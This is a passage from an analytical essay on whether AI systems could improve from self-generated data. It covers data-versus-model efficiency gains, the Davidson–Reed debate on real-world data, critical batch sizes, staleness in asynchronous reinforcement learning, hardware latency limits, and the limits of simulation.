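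Neither company's record shows how much a model can gain from data it generates itself, because both companies kept acquiring text, human work and computers throughout the period. Neither says how much of its training data came from models. A developer could measure the gain by freezing the human corpus, training one series of models on it alone and another on a mixture of it and self-generated text, and counting the compute used for generation. Roberts and colleagues did roughly this with five billion tokens, but nobody has published such a comparison at frontier scale.

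### Gains from data and gains from models

At a small scale it is possible to separate better data from better models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public text corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on many combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. (Comparing losses would have been unfair, because a model does best on text like its own corpus.)

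Data improvements raised efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, while model improvements raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The 155-fold gain at fixed compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also works out to 1.9-fold a year. The two studies measured different things over different periods, so the exact match is a coincidence, but both rates are far below tenfold a year.

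The 12-fold gain came from better text, not more of it. The 2019 corpus held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. That was already enough for a run with 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which uses only about 6 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Later corpora drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the text that most improves a model. A system with no new data could make many of the same selections by itself if it already had a huge unfiltered archive, but not if it had only the Reddit pages.

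The balance may be different in large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. Mohri and colleagues found that filtering eventually hurts performance. Patel and Han also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure for much research on models, because the main value of that research was to make large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

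Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. If models can't write text that substitutes for fresh human text, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because careful selection can only improve a fixed collection of text so far. They have no particular reason to expect models to fail at this. They also relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much past work on data consisted of trying a change and measuring the result. Automated researchers could probably do a lot of that work.

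Ivanov studied how much models improve when pretraining loss doesn't. The analysis used base-model loss and release date to predict scores on Epoch AI's capability index for 19 publicly available reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best publicly available models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress without any improvement in loss was about 52 percent as fast (the 95 percent interval is 35 to 75 percent).

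This suggests that progress would continue, at least for a while, after models had learned all they could from a corpus. But the release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months, including better problem sets, human examples and answers copied from stronger models, so the result isn't evidence that a closed system would progress at half speed. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies, or whether it would hold if post-training were the only way left to improve.

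### Davidson and Reed on real-world data

AI research itself may need data that doesn't exist yet. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes a disagreement about this between Tom Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Davidson expects automated researchers to solve the shortage by inventing a better learning algorithm. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in around 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more practice. AI could develop such an algorithm in digital environments, where practice is fast and a program can often check the result. If the algorithm learned law, computer games and drug discovery equally quickly, that would be good evidence that it was general. Testing it on a small sample of human-made tasks could then confirm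 that it also worked elsewhere.

Reed thinks the shortage would slow the process before it got that far. Researchers must judge which experiments are worth running, coordinate dozens of projects and operate enormous computer clusters. Much of the knowledge this requires exists only in the heads of people who do the work, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed argues that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would probably fail, and researchers would have to work out how to learn from this new kind of data. These delays could add several years. Reed also doubts that automated researchers would be especially good at inventing new paradigms, the step Davidson's scenario depends on.

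The market for training environments gives Reed's view some support. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks for AI companies. He told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts, and that trying to go too fast produces "slop". But he was describing how companies build environments now, with people in charge. Davidson argues that better algorithms would need fewer environments.

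In the growth model, real-world data is much like experiment compute, an input to research that doesn't automatically increase when A does. In effect, Davidson argues that research will need less real-world data as A improves, and Reed argues that it will need more at each new step. The driving example doesn't settle the disagreement, because a teenager has had at least sixteen years of experience of the physical world before the first lesson.

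Neither position describes a fully closed system. Davidson's requires some human-made tasks as a check, and Reed's requires large amounts of new data from people at work. Both expect AI to keep improving, and they disagree mainly about whether the shortage would delay this by months or years. Better evidence would come from measuring how much real-world practice successive models need to learn an unfamiliar job. If that amount fell steeply in jobs far from mathematics and programming, Davidson's position would be more likely to be right.

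## Limits set by time rather than compute

Most of the curves so far measure progress against compute, which leaves out how long the work takes. The longest ScaleRL run used 100,000 GPU-hours, which would be eleven years on one GPU, or ten hours on 10,000 if the work divided perfectly. But each update to a model starts from the result of the previous one, so the updates must happen in sequence, and extra machines can't shorten the serial time this takes.

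### Steps and examples

In each training step, a model processes a batch of examples and then adjusts its parameters once. Different machines can process different examples at the same time, so developers usually put more machines to work by enlarging the batch. A single example gives a noisy estimate of the best adjustment, and averaging over many examples reduces the noise. Once little noise remains, adding more examples barely improves the step.

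McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. With a batch of B examples, a step makes 1/(1 + B_crit/B) of the progress that a noiseless step would make, where B_crit is the critical batch size. To reach a given performance, training therefore needs

S = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B) steps

E = B · S = E_min · (1 + B/B_crit) examples

S_min is the number of steps with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the number of examples with a very small one. It follows that

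(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

| Batch size, relative to B_crit | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Finishing training in twice the minimum number of steps takes twice the minimum data, and finishing in 1.1 times the minimum number of steps takes eleven times the minimum data. If a developer at the critical batch size doubles both the machines and the batch, the training time falls from 2 units to 1.5. This cuts the time by a quarter rather than half, and uses 50 percent more compute.

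The derivation assumes that the loss has a simple shape and that each batch size uses its best learning rate. McCandlish and colleagues concede that many of their assumptions are unfounded, but the formula fitted most of their experiments well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compresses and reconstructs them, to more than 10 million observations for the video game Dota 2. It typically grew at least tenfold during a run, because the useful signal shrinks relative to the noise as a model improves. Training can therefore use more machines efficiently on harder tasks and in its later stages.

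### Newer measurements

For language models, the critical batch size seems to depend more on the amount of training text than on the size of the model. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes another team's fit of 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For a trillion tokens, that gives a critical batch of about 10 million tokens and a run of about 100,000 steps. For ten trillion, it gives about 30 million tokens and 340,000 steps. So ten times as much text takes more than three times as many sequential steps, even if the developer has enough machines. The fit comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, so these figures are a long extrapolation.

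The limit may be higher with other training methods. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens. The same fit gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for that amount of data, but the best loss changed by no more than 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens.

A developer can also enlarge the batch during training. According to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off in both 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. When the batch started small and grew during training, a 1-billion-parameter model took 43 percent fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly better loss.

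In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the answers in each batch before it can learn from them. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with batches of 512 to 32,768 answers. Up to 8,192, the model learned about as much from each answer at every batch size, so a batch of 8,192 needed about a sixteenth as many updates as a batch of 512. Above 8,192, the amount learned per answer varied with batch size. These results required raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When the batch was doubled without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67 percent more answers.

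Even on the same hardware, larger batches reduced training time by up to 29 percent, because chips generate text more efficiently when they work on many answers at once. A larger batch saves time only if this gain in speed outweighs any increase in the number of answers needed.

Many developers make several updates from each batch because generating the answers takes the most compute. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, made eight updates per batch and found that the limit on useful batch size was lower. Raising the learning rate tenfold reduced the estimated critical batch from about 9,000 answers to about 2,000. At the highest rate, training with batches of 4,096 took 2.3 times as many answers as training with batches of 512 to reach the same accuracy. Most of these experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the penalty also appeared in one with 7 billion.

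### Tasks that take hours

Suppose each attempt at a task lasts eight hours and training requires 1,000 updates in sequence. If every update waits for a fresh set of attempts, training takes 8,000 hours, or about 11 months, no matter how many attempts run at once. If 1,000 updates is the minimum even with an unlimited batch size, training at the critical batch size takes 2,000 updates, or about 22 months.

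GRPO compares each attempt at a task with the rest of its group, so it can't use any of them until the slowest one ends. *Pacemaker* (2026) gives an example in which seven of eight attempts finished within 148 seconds and the last took 470.

Developers avoid much of this waiting by updating the model while attempts are still running. Some of the training data is then stale, because an older version of the model produced it. Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, report that their company, General Reasoning, can normally tolerate a lag of up to eight updates. In the eight-hour example, this would allow one update an hour, and the 1,000 updates would take 42 days instead of 11 months. Training time would still grow with the length of the task. If each attempt lasted a week, an eight-update lag would allow one update every 21 hours, and training would take 2.4 years.

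The AI company Reflection describes a large run of this kind in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Over four weeks, 10,500 processors generated more than 100 million attempts. Reflection reports that performance was still improving with compute and showed no sign of a plateau.

Other systems handle long attempts differently:

- *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) pauses a long attempt when the model changes and resumes it with the new version, so one attempt can contain the work of several models.
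- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) discards only the tokens that are too old and learns from the rest of the attempt. Its developers also build up a stock of attempts before the first update, because the short ones finish first and would otherwise dominate early training.
- *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) makes one attempt at each problem and learns from it as soon as it ends. This removes the wait for the rest of the group, but also the comparison that shows whether an attempt was better than usual.

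Staleness can destabilise training. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of updates, k, between refreshes of the copy of the model that writes the answers. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/k. If progress per update is proportional to the learning rate, then once training reaches the stability limit, fitting twice as many updates into each attempt halves the progress from each update and leaves total progress unchanged. A lower learning rate can also delay a collapse without preventing it, which makes a short test misleading.

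These experiments used plain GRPO and mostly models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters. Corrections may allow more lag. For example, *Stale but Stable* (2026) limits how far the oldest tokens can move the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while a model writes an attempt from the lag that builds up while the finished attempt waits to be used. Better scheduling can shorten the wait, but not the time the model takes to write the attempt.

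### Rewarding unfinished work

A system can also learn before an attempt ends if something can judge the work so far. If a checker could score the work after each hour of an eight-hour task, the system could update every hour without using old data. Some tasks, such as a programming project with separate tests for each component, allow this. But a program can pass its early tests and still have a design that makes the later parts impossible.

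More often, the judge is a learned critic that estimates how likely an unfinished attempt is to succeed. Taylor and Taylor recommend this for attempts that last weeks, because machines would sit idle even if work and training overlapped. A critic avoids staleness but introduces bias, because training now rewards whatever the critic overrates. The critic also has to learn from finished attempts, so it is least reliable when the system moves on to tasks longer than any it has completed. Schaul's feedback condition applies here too, because saving time can mean replacing an exact verdict with an estimate.

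### Delays inside the hardware

Even a single training step takes some minimum time. A model's layers have to run in order, and each calculation needs time to start and to pass its result between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month run could be. They assumed 100 layers, two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication. A step then takes at least

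4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the run could process about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND formula, this would use about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs. Under these assumptions, a larger run could not finish in three months, no matter how many chips it used.

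Efficiency falls much earlier. Above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, chips like Nvidia's H100 would spend so much time moving data that they would run at less than 80 percent of their normal efficiency. Each additional chip would still help, but by less than the one before.

Both limits depend heavily on batch size. Doubling the batch doubles the text a model can process in three months, which allows a model twice as large and a run with four times the compute. The compute at which efficiency drops is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, because estimates of how fast the critical batch grows differ. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows as C^(1/6), where C is training compute, which puts the drop at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs. If it grows as C^0.33, as DeepSeek's data suggested, the drop moves to 3 × 10³³ FLOPs. The fit quoted in *Power Lines* falls between the two, at about C^0.24 if text and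 model size grow together.

The 2024 calculation still seems to be the most complete. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, its lower figure was about a hundred times the compute of the largest training run at the time. But Epoch AI has projected that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs will probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and its *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

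Longer training runs help only up to a point. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth in compute would have to come from using more chips at once, which is subject to the hardware limits.

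Hardware delays also slow a system that generates its own data, because a language model generates tokens one at a time. Under the same assumptions, each token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, since generation uses only the forward half of a training step. Taylor and Taylor guess that years of work on a problem like Fermat's Last Theorem might correspond to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Generating ten billion tokens in a single chain would take almost seven months. A small model can shorten this by drafting several tokens for the large one to check at once.

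Dividing the work can save far more time. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for the Navier–Stokes problem, which would take one agent more than seven years at this speed. About 10,000 agents finished in 88 hours. This worked because the agents could pursue many approaches separately, which isn't possible for an argument in which every step depends on the one before.

### Waiting for the world

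More compute can't speed up some kinds of feedback. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Both improve by repeated practice, but cars have taken decades rather than hours because safety and practical constraints limit the speed of each round of learning. A larger fleet collects more miles a day, much as a larger batch contains more examples, but the developer still has to test each new version cautiously before putting it in every car. The next version depends on the results of that test.

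Medical trials have the same structure. Suppose 2 percent of patients have a heart attack each year, and researchers need to observe 100 heart attacks to judge a drug. They could follow 5,000 patients for a year or 50,000 for about five weeks. But if the drug takes two years to have an effect, the five-week trial will miss it however many patients enrol. Transformer gives the extreme example of medicines that slow ageing, where an AI system might have to wait 60 years to confirm the effect.

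Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring an early sign, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome that matters. This is the medical equivalent of a critic that scores unfinished work. Measuring the early sign saves years if it predicts the outcome, but misleads researchers if a drug improves one without the other.

### What a simulator can replace

Simulation removes the wait when the simulator applies the same rules as the task. A simulated chess game is a real chess game, and running a program on a test machine usually gives the result a user would get. Simulation also removes the wait for a physical system if scientists know the governing equations and starting conditions well enough and have the compute to solve the equations.

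If the simulator is only an approximation, its errors limit what more practice can achieve. Suppose a driving program fails once per million simulated miles, but the simulator leaves out an unusual kind of roadworks that causes ten more failures per million miles on real roads. Halving the simulated failures would reduce the real total only from 11 to 10.5 per million miles. More training may even increase failures on real roads, if the program finds manoeuvres that work only because of a flaw in the simulator.

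Finding such flaws requires comparing the simulator with new measurements from the real world, which brings back part of the wait. For cars, simulation can still save a lot of time, because developers can practise in it and use the road mainly for checking. It helps much less with a drug for ageing, because nobody has the decades of results needed to check a simulation of its effects. Transformer describes sceptics' argument that current models don't represent messy real environments well enough to simulate them, and won't until they have data from those environments.

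Recorded data can also shorten the wait for results. In General Reasoning's KellyBench, AI agents bet on a season of Premier League football using historical matches and prices, and all the frontier models that Taylor and Taylor tested lost money on average. An agent can play through the season without waiting for it to unfold, but the season had to happen first, and the recorded prices can't react to the agent's bets as a real market might.

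### Waits in a closed system

A closed system receives nothing from patients, road tests or human graders, so it never has to wait for them. This saves time only on questions that can be answered from what the system already has.

Learning and computing still take time because updates must happen in sequence, long attempts must run their full length, and data must pass through a model's layers in order. AlphaZero could train for chess in nine hours because each game was short and thousands of chips could generate games at once. A theorem-proving system with an equally exact checker would learn far more slowly if each proof took a month of sequential reasoning.

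The same applies to AI systems that improve their own training methods. With r above 1, the research growth model allows infinitely many doublings of efficiency in a finite time. But if every doubling requires at least one new training run, and a run takes at least a month, progress can't exceed one doubling a month. This limit would rule out an infinite speed-up but still allow efficiency to grow about 4,000-fold in a year.
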